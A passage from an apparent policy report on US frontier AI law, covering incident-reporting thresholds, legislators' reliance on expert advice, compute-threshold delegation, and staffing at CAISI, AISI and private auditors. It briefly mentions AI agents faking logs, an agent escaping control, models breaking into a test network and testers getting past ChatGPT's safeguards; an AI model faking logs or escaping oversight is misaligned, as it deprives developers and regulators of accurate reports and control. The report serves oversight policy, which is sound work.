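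This test would cover the breach of Hugging Face, all four of Anthropic's incidents, and the cases at Meta and Google. It would leave out an agent that cheats on a task inside its own sandbox. The number of reports would also be manageable, because only about ten such incidents became public in 2026. The true number is surely higher, but even ten times as many would mean about two reports a week.

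It wouldn't cover every near miss. Theft of the weights would need its own clause, as in the FRONTIER Act, and so would an agent that fakes its logs without leaving the developer's network. For the faked logs, drafters could keep the existing deception clause but delete the requirement to demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, which a developer can rarely judge in the first 72 hours. They could then ask for these events in the quarterly summaries that large developers must already send, so officials would see a pattern without getting a separate report for each faked log.

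## What legislators can leave to experts

Legislators who also have to deal with farm subsidies and highway funding can't master training compute, test design and incident definitions. They have to rely on experts, either by taking their advice and then deciding, or by letting them decide.

### The case for needing little technical knowledge

Congress regulates medicines without knowing much pharmacology. Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to provide "substantial evidence" that it works, from well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Legislators chose that standard of proof, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration decide whether a particular trial meets it. Similarly, in aviation, Congress tells the Federal Aviation Administration to set minimum safety standards, and the agency's engineers write them. McCubbins notes in *Abdication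 or Delegation?* that Congress has relied on executive officials to fill in the details of laws since the start of the Republic.

Pevnick argues in *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy* that representatives deal with too many subjects to be expected to have an engineer's knowledge of bridges or an epidemiologist's knowledge of disease. Some of the largest choices in AI law, such as how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable or who should pay for the harm, aren't technical. Fourie (2025) argues in *Deciding How to Respond* that AI regulation is too ambiguous and contested for a mainly technical approach.

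Demanding full understanding could also give the industry a veto. Companies will always know more about their products than legislators do, so they could answer any bill by saying that its sponsors don't understand the technology. Schneider (2024) argues in *Innovation amnesia* that news stories about legislators' ignorance help companies make this claim. Schneider thinks legislators already have the more relevant expertise, in exercising power. Ride-hailing apps were new, for example, but whether their drivers were employees was a familiar kind of question, which legislators could judge without knowing how the apps matched drivers with passengers.

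Schneider's argument works well for labor law and less well for a compute threshold, where a mistake in one exponent can determine whether the law covers anyone. Schneider accepts that technical expertise may help regulators apply old principles to new technologies.

People who don't know the details of a policy can also take a cue from someone whose interests they know. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance ballot measures. Lupia (2004), in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, summarizes an exit poll in which poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed ones. Lupia adds that most legislators rely on similar shortcuts for most bills.

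This shortcut is less reliable for frontier AI because the companies' positions are harder to interpret. OpenAI once opposed California's SB 53 and now wants a stronger version. A large developer might support a rule because it would protect the public or because it would cost smaller rivals more.

### The case for being able to judge advice

The strongest objection to relying on experts is that a legislator who can't judge advice can't tell which expert to trust. Credentials often don't help. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047, while Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. All five are among the best-known researchers in the field, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks.

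Medicines and aircraft are also less reassuring examples than they seem. In 1938, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe, after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. It did not require proof that drugs worked until after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. If legislators wait for disasters to show which experts were right about AI, they may act too late, because the worst case is a catastrophe.

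In aviation, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The agency's engineers didn't fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Congress had long encouraged the agency to delegate such work to manufacturers, but tightened the rules in 2020.

But judging advice takes much less knowledge than producing it. An aide needed only the current draft of SB 1047 to see that Li's complaint about it was out of date. The two cases therefore conflict less than they seem. Legislators can leave a great deal to experts if they have some way to check the advice they get, and political scientists and economists have studied when that is possible.

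### When a listener can learn from an expert

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins ask when a listener with little information can learn enough from a speaker to choose as a better-informed person would. The listener must choose between two options, such as accepting or rejecting an amendment. The speaker says whether the amendment is better or worse for the listener, and may lie. The listener isn't sure whether the speaker knows the answer or wants the same outcome.

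If a legislator has nothing else to go on, an expert's advice is useful only if the expert may know something and is more likely than not to share the legislator's interests. How much more likely this must be depends on what the legislator already believes. Suppose a legislator thinks an amendment is 80% likely to be good, with equal stakes either way, and an expert who is certain to know says it is bad. An expert who shares the legislator's interests would tell the truth, while one with opposed interests would lie.

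If the legislator thinks there is a 70% chance that their interests match, the two explanations for the expert's statement compare like this:

- The amendment is good and the expert is lying: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- The amendment is bad and the expert is honest: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

The legislator should still vote for it. The advice should change the vote only if the chance of shared interests is above 80%.

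Lupia and McCubbins distinguish being persuaded from choosing well. A legislator who wrongly believes that a witness is impartial will follow the witness's advice and may vote for a harmful clause. But some outside conditions make a witness more likely to be honest, even when the witness and the legislator have different interests.

A penalty for lying can give legislators some reason to trust an expert. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), an article about legislatures, gives an example in which an adviser gains $8 if the legislature accepts plan X and $13 if it accepts plan Y, and a lie costs the adviser $10. If both plans are bad for the legislature, the adviser will lie about Y but not about X. The penalty prevents only lies that are worth less than the penalty, which is a serious limit when one clause can be worth billions of dollars to a developer. Lying to Congress can be a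 crime, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that a confident forecast about a model was a lie.

The second is verification. A developer has less reason to understate a model's training compute if an official is likely to check the figure against records of the chips used. The third is costly effort, which shows how much an outcome matters to someone. If a company spends millions of dollars fighting one clause, legislators can infer that the clause would affect the company, but not whether it is good for the public.

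Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory on people who earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and in some trials the adviser earned money when the subject predicted wrongly. The subjects generally followed advice when the theory predicted they would, and penalties and verification helped them choose well. However, legislators may never learn whether a witness was right about a threshold, while everyone can see the result of a coin toss within seconds.

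The 1994 article applies the same reasoning to delegation, in which an expert makes a proposal and the legislature accepts or rejects it.

| | The expert's best proposal is also best for the legislature | The expert wants something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Legislators can tell whether the proposal beats existing policy** | They get their best policy | They can reject anything worse than existing policy |
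| **Legislators can't tell** | The expert offers their best policy, but they may reject it | They may accept something worse than existing policy |

Legislators need either an expert who shares their goals or enough knowledge to compare a proposal with current law. They don't need to be able to write the proposal themselves. But this comparison protects them less in AI than in most fields, because models keep improving while the law stays the same. The level of risk therefore changes even when a legislature rejects a flawed bill and keeps its existing policy.

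### How much a biased expert can credibly say

Experts often have to advise on a number, such as a threshold, rather than on a yes-or-no vote. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an expert can credibly convey when their interests differ from those of the person they advise.

In the simplest version, the best choice for the legislator is a number, ω, that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the expert knows ω. The expert wants the legislator to choose ω + b, so b is the gap between their interests. If the legislator chooses a, the legislator loses (a − ω)² and the expert loses (a − ω − b)². What the expert says doesn't directly affect either loss, and nobody can check it.

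Exact advice can't be credible under these conditions. If the legislator believed it, the expert would add b to the true number, ω, and if the legislator then subtracted b, the expert would add more. Vaguer advice can be credible, because an expert who can only say "low" or "high" can't exaggerate slightly. The expert divides the scale into intervals and says which one contains ω, and the legislator chooses the middle of that interval. This works only if an expert whose number lies exactly on a border is equally happy with either message, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it.

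The intervals have to fit between 0 and 1, which limits how many there can be. The largest number of distinct messages that can be credible is the smallest whole number that is at least

−1/2 + (1/2) × √(1 + 2/b).

With b = 0.02, this expression is about 4.52, so five messages are possible. With b = 0.1, it is about 1.79, so two are possible. With b = 0.25, it is exactly 1, so only one message is possible, and it conveys no information because the expert would send it whatever the truth was.

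These gaps are small in practice. Suppose the right compute threshold is between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means 10^25, 0.5 means 10^26 and 1 means 10^27.

| Gap (b) | Threshold the expert wants, compared with the legislator's ideal | Credible messages | What the legislator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | About 10% higher | 5 | Which of five ranges contains the right figure, with borders at about 1.2 × 10^25, 2.1 × 10^25, 5.2 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26 |
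| 0.1 | About 60% higher | 2 | Whether the right figure is above or below about 4 × 10^25 |
| 0.25 | About three times as high | 1 | Nothing |

In this example, a developer that wants a threshold about three times as high as the legislator's ideal can't tell the legislator anything useful. The thresholds in EU and American law differ by a factor of ten.

The ranges are also uneven. With b = 0.02, the lowest covers 4% of the scale and the highest covers 36%. An expert known to want a high threshold can therefore be more precise when recommending a low one. Legislators use the same reasoning when they pay special attention to a company that asks for stricter rules on itself.

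The table shows the most that advice can convey. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020), which restates these results, notes that any smaller number of messages is also a stable outcome, but that both sides do worse on average with fewer. Experts are therefore also worse off when legislators can't believe them.

The theory makes strong assumptions: the expert knows the right answer exactly, the legislator knows the size of b, and they speak only once, so the expert has no reputation to protect. A lobbyist who hopes to return next year has more reason to be honest, but a legislator who doesn't know b may trust the expert too much. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, note that people in laboratory tests often reveal more than the theory predicts.

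One study gave the expert's role to eight AI models, which revealed far more information than the theory predicts. The models mostly reported the true number plus the expert's bias, b, so a listener who knew b could subtract it. This is mildly good news for aides who use chatbots, although they aren't told the bias of a real chatbot.

### Second opinions and checks

Asking a second expert can help when the first is biased, depending on which way the second is biased. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's theory to two experts who speak in turn. It shows that a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If the experts can also rebut each other, the listener may learn the whole truth.

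If two large developers both benefit from a high threshold, a committee that hears from both may learn no more than it would from one. It would do better to hear from a developer and a critic who wants a lower threshold, and let each respond to the other's figures. The usual hearing format leaves little time for this, because each witness reads a statement and members take turns asking questions.

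*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, by contrast, shows that a second expert can help even when equally or more biased than the first, and that the decision-maker prefers equal biases to opposite ones. The results differ because this decision-maker can commit in advance to a way of using the advice, including an element of surprise. Legislators can rarely make such a commitment, since they can change their minds before a vote, so Krishna and Morgan's result is probably the better guide to hearings.

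Checking the facts helps more directly, but only if checks are likely to catch a lie. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) models a speaker who chooses a reporting strategy in advance and a listener who sometimes detects lies. When detection is unlikely, the speaker lies more often to compensate, and the listener gains nothing. The model differs from Crawford and Sobel's, but it suggests that rare spot checks of developers' compute figures might achieve very little.

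### Whether officials change their minds

These theories assume that officials adjust their beliefs sensibly when they get good information. The experimental evidence on this is mixed.

For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), Nathan Lee surveyed state and local policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings suited Republicans' usual views and others suited Democrats'. In both cases, the policymakers shifted their beliefs and policy preferences toward the evidence.

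Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini's *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) tested whether research changes what mayors do as well as what they believe, in experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In another, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

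That is a large effect for one piece of information, but reminder letters were cheap and simple, they brought in money, and nobody was lobbying against them. Acting on a finding that developers need much better security would cost powerful companies a lot, and they would pay experts to dispute the finding.

Other studies found that politicians engage in motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence to fit what they already believe. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians simple figures comparing two providers of a service, such as two schools. When one provider was labeled public and the other private, politicians were more likely to misread figures that contradicted their views on privatization. Giving them more evidence made this worse. In a later study, Christensen and Moynihan found that asking Danish politicians to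 justify their answers made them rely more on their prior attitudes.

The results may differ because Lee presented findings as settled expert knowledge, while the Danish politicians had to interpret figures themselves on a question that has long divided left and right. Legislators may therefore respond better to a clear statement of what experts agree on than to test results they have to interpret. AI safety also doesn't yet divide the American parties as clearly as privatization divides Danish ones, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. Evidence may have more influence now than it will if the parties take opposing sides.

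None of these experiments asked officials to choose between experts who disagreed, which is the harder problem in AI policy. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found another problem. Policymakers gave too little weight to how uncertain a study's results were, and responded more to good news than to bad. An official with both habits would be too easily reassured by a model that passed a few hundred safety trials.

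### A threshold in the statute or in an agency's rule

These findings bear on whether legislators should fix a compute threshold in the statute or let an agency set it. The usual argument for an agency is that it has more expertise and can act faster. Crawford and Sobel's numbers also support letting the agency decide. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that when a decision-maker's interests and an expert's don't differ too much, the decision-maker does better to let the expert decide than to ask for advice.

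If the agency's preferred threshold always differs from the legislator's ideal by b = 0.1, letting the agency set the threshold gives the legislator a squared loss of 0.01. If the legislator instead chose the threshold after getting one of two vague messages from the agency, the average loss would be about 0.031, or three times as much. In this example, delegation is better until b reaches about 0.29.

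Legislators can't know in advance how far an agency's views will be from their own, because future presidents will appoint officials with different views. They can limit how far the agency may move the threshold, setting a maximum if they fear officials who are too friendly to the industry and a minimum if they fear overreach. The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering the threshold protects only against overreach, so a legislator who worries more about catastrophic risk would want a maximum.

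An agency's rule, unlike the proposals in Lupia and McCubbins' theory, also takes effect unless Congress stops it. Overturning it takes a vote of both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Being able to recognize a bad rule therefore helps legislators less after they have delegated the decision than before.

Agencies can be slow too. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates of six months to over four years for issuing a federal rule, with averages of 3.5 years at the FDA and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would drop to about a fifth of its starting level during an average transportation rulemaking and to about a fiftieth during an FDA one. Congress can shorten the process by letting an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterward,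 or by setting a deadline too short for the normal procedure.

The power to update a number also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In 1972, the US Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The threshold was still the same fifty years later, although prices had risen about sevenfold.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI. Ball proposes that the government license competing private bodies to certify developers, who would join voluntarily in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Legislators would not have to judge developers themselves, but they would still need a way to tell whether the private bodies were doing their job.

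The courts have made it riskier for Congress to delegate to agencies by writing vague laws. From 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous federal statute it administered, as long as the interpretation was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still consider an agency's expertise, but they don't have to accept its interpretation.

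The Court also said that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within that power and explained its decision properly. The FRONTIER Act gives this power for its compute threshold but not for "loss of control". If a developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce disagreed about whether an escaped agent counted as a loss of control, a judge would decide and would not have to accept the Under Secretary's view. Legislators who leave a term vague so that experts can define it may now be leaving the definition to a court.

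Van Arsdale and Frazier identify two other legal limits. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, and a court could treat the definition of frontier AI as one of them. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied this lenient test again in 2025 when it upheld a federal telecommunications fund. A threshold clause that states its purpose and the factors to consider should satisfy both requirements.

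Congress can also tie purely technical details in a law to a standard that experts keep revising. Federal drug law, for example, defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book, including its future editions. Agencies can't do this in their regulations, which have to name a specific version of a standard. Congress could use the same method for the rules on counting training compute, once a standards body had written them.

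The best choice is probably for the statute to state the threshold's purpose and a starting number, and to expressly let an agency raise or lower that number within limits and on a deadline. Legislators could vote on this without knowing how to estimate a model's training compute, but they would need to understand what the number is for and what could happen if the agency raised or lowered it too far.

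## Agency staffing: who can carry out the rules

If Congress lets an agency change a compute threshold, the agency needs specialists who can work out where to set it. Other duties in frontier AI laws also require specialists, and AI developers pay them far more than governments do.

### The skills each task takes

| Task | What the official has to be able to do | Where people with the skill usually work |
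|---|---|---|
| Reading a risk framework | Notice missing threats and promises too vague to break | AI safety research, bank supervision |
| Checking a compute estimate | Compare a developer's figure with chip and training records | AI engineering, data centers |
| Running an evaluation | Build a realistic test and draw out the model's full ability | AI developers, government institutes, nonprofit evaluators |
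| Investigating an incident | Reconstruct what agents did from huge and possibly faked logs | Security firms, intelligence agencies |
| Licensing an auditor | Judge an applicant's methods and independence, and repeat some of its tests | Financial regulation, plus all of the above |

Checking a compute estimate is the easiest of these tasks. An engineer with the right records could probably do it in a few days, and there would be few estimates to check. Evaluations take much longer. AISI, Britain's testing institute, spent five months preparing the network that OpenAI's models broke into. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that evaluators must also read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed.

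A lawyer alone can't tell whether the tests a developer promises in its framework would find anything. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* argues that agencies should hire more engineers and have them work closely with their lawyers. Both authors work for Norm Ai, which sells AI tools for regulatory compliance. They mainly want to make rules easier for businesses that use AI, but their advice applies at least as well to officials who supervise developers.

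### CAISI's money and people

On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce (2026). CAISI, the department's testing body, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Federal officials therefore now use "super intelligence" for all AI, but Senator Sanders' bill uses it only for the systems it would ban, so an aide who reads both will need to distinguish the two meanings.

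FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported that Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. IFP also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brings the total to about $15 million a year. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, calls the whole $15 million an appropriation, but about $5 million a year comes from the loan, which covers only those two years.

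In June the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill to put the center into law. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew his amendment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the lower figure to a $20 million ceiling that the House Appropriations Committee had set for such bills.

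Dividing these budgets by IFP's estimated cost per employee gives the number of staff they could fund. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 and a full cost of about $350,000 per employee, which rises to about $454,000 with its allowances for overhead, contractors and computing.

| Yearly budget | Source of the figure | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 (FedScoop) | 22 |
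| $15 million | The same plus half of the loan (IFP) | 33 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 (Roll Call) | 44 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 (IFP) | 59 |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of the center's AI readiness tasks (IFP) | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment (Roll Call) | 220 |

These numbers are rough, because a real agency would pay its office staff less and its best researchers more. IFP also wants the center to grow, so its $84 million figure may be high. But even the administration requested much more than the House bill would allow.

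The center has many duties besides testing American models. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent institute, NIST, lists checking foreign models for back doors, tracking international competition, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan involve the Commerce Department, and predicts that the department will struggle to find the expertise.

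The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna to the Commerce Secretary (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, left around the same time. On 8 November the center still had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

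Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's remaining senior officials will move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move could bring the center more influence and money, but critics told ABC News that officials might soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

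Outsiders have little recent work by which to judge the center's testing of American models. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the center from publishing model assessments in June, and the recent assessments on NIST's list of the center's publications are all of Chinese models. ABC News's report that the center has stopped publishing its research is too broad, because the list includes later work on Chinese models and, under the center's new name, practices for handling incidents during training and a draft guide to measuring how much help a model gives.

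Good staff also need decision-makers to listen to them. This year, the center tested one of Anthropic's models days before the administration put export controls on that model and another. Transformer found that the test results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers.

### Britain, the EU and the states

Britain's institute, AISI, is much larger than CAISI. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the department that then housed AISI, says the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. ABC News puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million, while Transformer puts it at almost six times CAISI's $15 million. Both comparisons imply a budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

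The $84 million estimate, based on tasks, is a better guide to what the United States should spend on this work than Britain's share of government spending. IFP calculates that matching that share would take $850 million, but testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

AISI's extra staff seem to help it find weaknesses in models. Its testers got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Developers decide what goes into those documents, so CAISI may have found problems that the developers left out.

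AISI has no power to make a developer do anything, and Britain has no frontier AI law for it to enforce. AISI can also be hard for legislators to reach. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and then proposed a date when members were away.

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that AISI lacks. The European Commission said in 2024 that the office would employ more than 140 people, but only some of them supervise frontier developers, because the office also handles research funding and innovation policy. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That would pay for roughly seven or eight CAISI employees for three years. Contractors can supply tests, but the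 Commission's own staff still have to decide whether a result justifies a fine.

The state agencies have a narrower job, since they mostly receive reports and don't test models. New York's Department of Financial Services is probably the best prepared. It already supervises banks and insurers, and since 2017 has required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. California's emergency services office has a cybersecurity center to take the reports. The center helps with a break-in, but less with deciding whether a model deceived its developer. Illinois's emergency management agency will face the same difficulty.

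A state that receives few reports needs one or two people who can tell when a report is incomplete and know which outside experts to call, but it doesn't need its own evaluation team. The three states could share these staff because the definitions in their laws are nearly identical.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act would give nearly all of its administrative work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the LessWrong post, the bill creates the office in one line of its definitions and gives it no money or special hiring powers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, unlike the department's other under secretaries. Skipping the vote would be quicker, but nobody outside the department would have to examine the candidate's technical knowledge.

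The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules: the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the criteria for when a change to a model or framework is large enough to matter. The IVO rules alone would have to cover conflicts of interest, applications, assessments and the loss of a license. Within the same 180 days, the office would also have to set up confidential channels for incident and risk reports.

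This schedule is very tight for an office with no staff. The federal government has recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a post. If the office then gave the public 60 days to comment on its draft rules, it would have 20 days left to write them and answer the comments. It could save time by borrowing staff from CAISI, but that would take people away from testing.

Once the rules were in place, the volume of paperwork would be manageable. Suppose ten large developers each send four risk summaries and one compliance audit a year, six of them also get two IVO reports, and developers report 100 incidents. That makes about 160 documents a year, plus frameworks and transparency reports for new models. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), state attorneys general could choose to receive reports too, so the office carrying out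 the rules might have to answer their questions.

Some of these documents would be harder to handle because they would need a fast, expert response. Before the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop using a model, someone would have to establish what the model had done, whether it was likely to do it again, and why this amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would probably challenge the order in court, so the written findings would have to withstand criticism from its engineers. The office would need people with this expertise on staff before an emergency begins.

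The two House bills also assign the new duties and the funding to different offices. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI up to $20 million a year, while the FRONTIER Act never mentions CAISI and gives the duties to an office without a budget. The earlier discussion draft had combined the duties and the funding, with $100 million a year for CAISI and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Obernolte sponsors both bills, so he presumably knows this. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, the Under Secretary could collect fees for some filings but would depend on the Commerce Department for most of the money.

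### Pay and hiring rules

Kratsios told the House science committee in July that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Large developers have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares. The highest salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington (GS-15) was $195,200 in 2025. According to IFP, NIST can pay some senior scientists more than that through special job categories, and would need to use them for team leaders.

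Britain pays digital specialists more than its normal pay scale allows by adding a technical allowance to the base salary. Most offers for AISI's research jobs are between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution worth 28.97% of the base. At $1.30 to the pound, the top of that range is about $190,000, slightly less than the American pay limit that is said to deter experts. London salaries are lower than San Francisco's, so the same pay is more competitive there. Even so, AISI has hired people who could have earned more elsewhere, including a computer scientist who told The Star that he had turned down San Francisco. Access to unreleased models and a stable place to work may matter as much as another $50,000.

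Hiring rules cause separate problems. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* criticizes ordinary federal recruitment for requiring rigid candidate rankings and interview quotas. Agencies can get permission to hire directly for some jobs, which avoids many of these requirements. The institute also argues that strong protections against dismissal make agencies reluctant to hire. But an AI researcher considering a job at CAISI in 2026 would probably worry more about having too little job security, because its director had stayed in the role for only four days.

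After an executive order in October 2023, the Biden administration let agencies hire AI specialists directly to speed up hiring. By July 2024, the White House had counted more than 200 hires across the government. Few of them worked on frontier models, because most agencies wanted help using AI in their own work.

In early 2025, the Trump administration dismissed thousands of federal employees who were still on probation, usually the first year or two in a job. People hired in the recruitment drive were among the most at risk of dismissal. The administration also closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies. Recruiters in any later drive have to persuade candidates that the same thing won't happen to them.

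Kratsios wants experts to come to the government for "tours of duty". CAISI already offers guest research posts and regular jobs, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and IFP suggests borrowing staff from universities and other agencies. These arrangements avoid the pay problem when the home employer keeps paying the salary. But someone on a two-year tour would see only about four IVO reports on each company before leaving, and CAISI would then lose that experience. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI hire "critical technical experts" but caps their number. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew the amendment because he didn't yet know the right number.

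### Whether private auditors can fill the gap

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see private auditors as a way around these staffing problems. Trahan's office describes IVOs as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". An IVO can offer market salaries, hire someone within weeks and charge the developer for the work. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, likes that the bill would use the industry's own specialists and leave the Commerce Department to set the licensing criteria. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, adds that competing auditors could keep improving their methods, while a testing method written into a statute would soon become outdated.

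These are real advantages, and no plausible budget would let CAISI audit every large developer in depth this year. But private auditors would recruit from the same small group of people as CAISI, and CAISI's whole budget would not pay for the 36 or so specialists they might need. Some of an IVO's easiest hires would be CAISI's staff, who already know how to test models and earn less than the IVO could offer.

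The main objection is that a regulator without experts can't tell a good audit from a bad one. It could check that an IVO had filed its report on time and declared its conflicts of interest, but not whether the auditors had tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability. The threat of losing a license would deter careless auditing only if the regulator had its own testers to find errors before an accident exposed them.

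Financial regulators employ their own inspectors. After accounting firms missed the fraud at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect their audits. The board's 2025 budget was about $400 million, but it oversees hundreds of firms, so an AI regulator would need far less. The largest banks are closer in number to AI developers. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for six AI developers would need 90 to 120 people and, at IFP's costs, $41 million to $54 million a year.

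A regulator that relies on private auditors could manage with fewer staff. It would need enough people to examine license applications, repeat a sample of the auditors' tests without warning, and advise on an emergency order. A team of 30 or 40 might be enough, which is close to what H.R. 9363 would pay for if the center had no other duties. Supporters of IVOs should want a better-funded regulator too, because a license gives little assurance if nobody can check the work behind it. Regulators could charge developers for supervision, as bank regulators often charge banks, so taxpayers wouldn't have to fund it.

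### Officials who come from developers, or leave for them

Most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, or could get a job at one. An official may go easy on a former employer out of loyalty, or on a possible future employer in the hope of a job. Even without a job offer, officials who spend every week with a company's staff over a long period may start to see its problems as the staff do, which can have a similar effect.

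Burns's removal shows how this concern can get mixed up with politics. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. A rule against hiring anyone from a developer would treat all developers equally, but it would also have excluded Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. A better rule would bar former employees from cases involving their old company and require them to sell their shares in it.

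Research on other regulators is mixed. In 2015 deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because a reputation for skill helped them get hired. But they also found signs of leniency among some lawyers in Washington. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

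The difference may depend on what the next employer values. A law firm that defends clients against the regulator wants someone who knows how to build a strong case, whereas a company that has applied for a patent benefits directly from a generous examiner. An official who licenses IVOs is more like the patent examiner, because the few firms that need a favorable decision could also offer the official a job.

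US law bars former officials for life from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled, and bars senior ones from lobbying their old agency for a year. It doesn't stop them from taking a job with a company they regulated and advising it behind the scenes. Congress could make officials wait a year or two before joining an IVO they had licensed or a developer they had supervised. A long wait would deter the people Kratsios hopes to attract for short tours, so Congress might have to pay them while they wait.

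## Advisers inside legislatures

Agency specialists work for a president or a governor, so a legislator who asks them about a bill is relying on the people the legislature is supposed to oversee. Senator Edward Bartlett complained about this in 1963, saying that committees too often depended on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1972 Congress created its own office of technical advisers, which it closed in 1995 and has only partly replaced.

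### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

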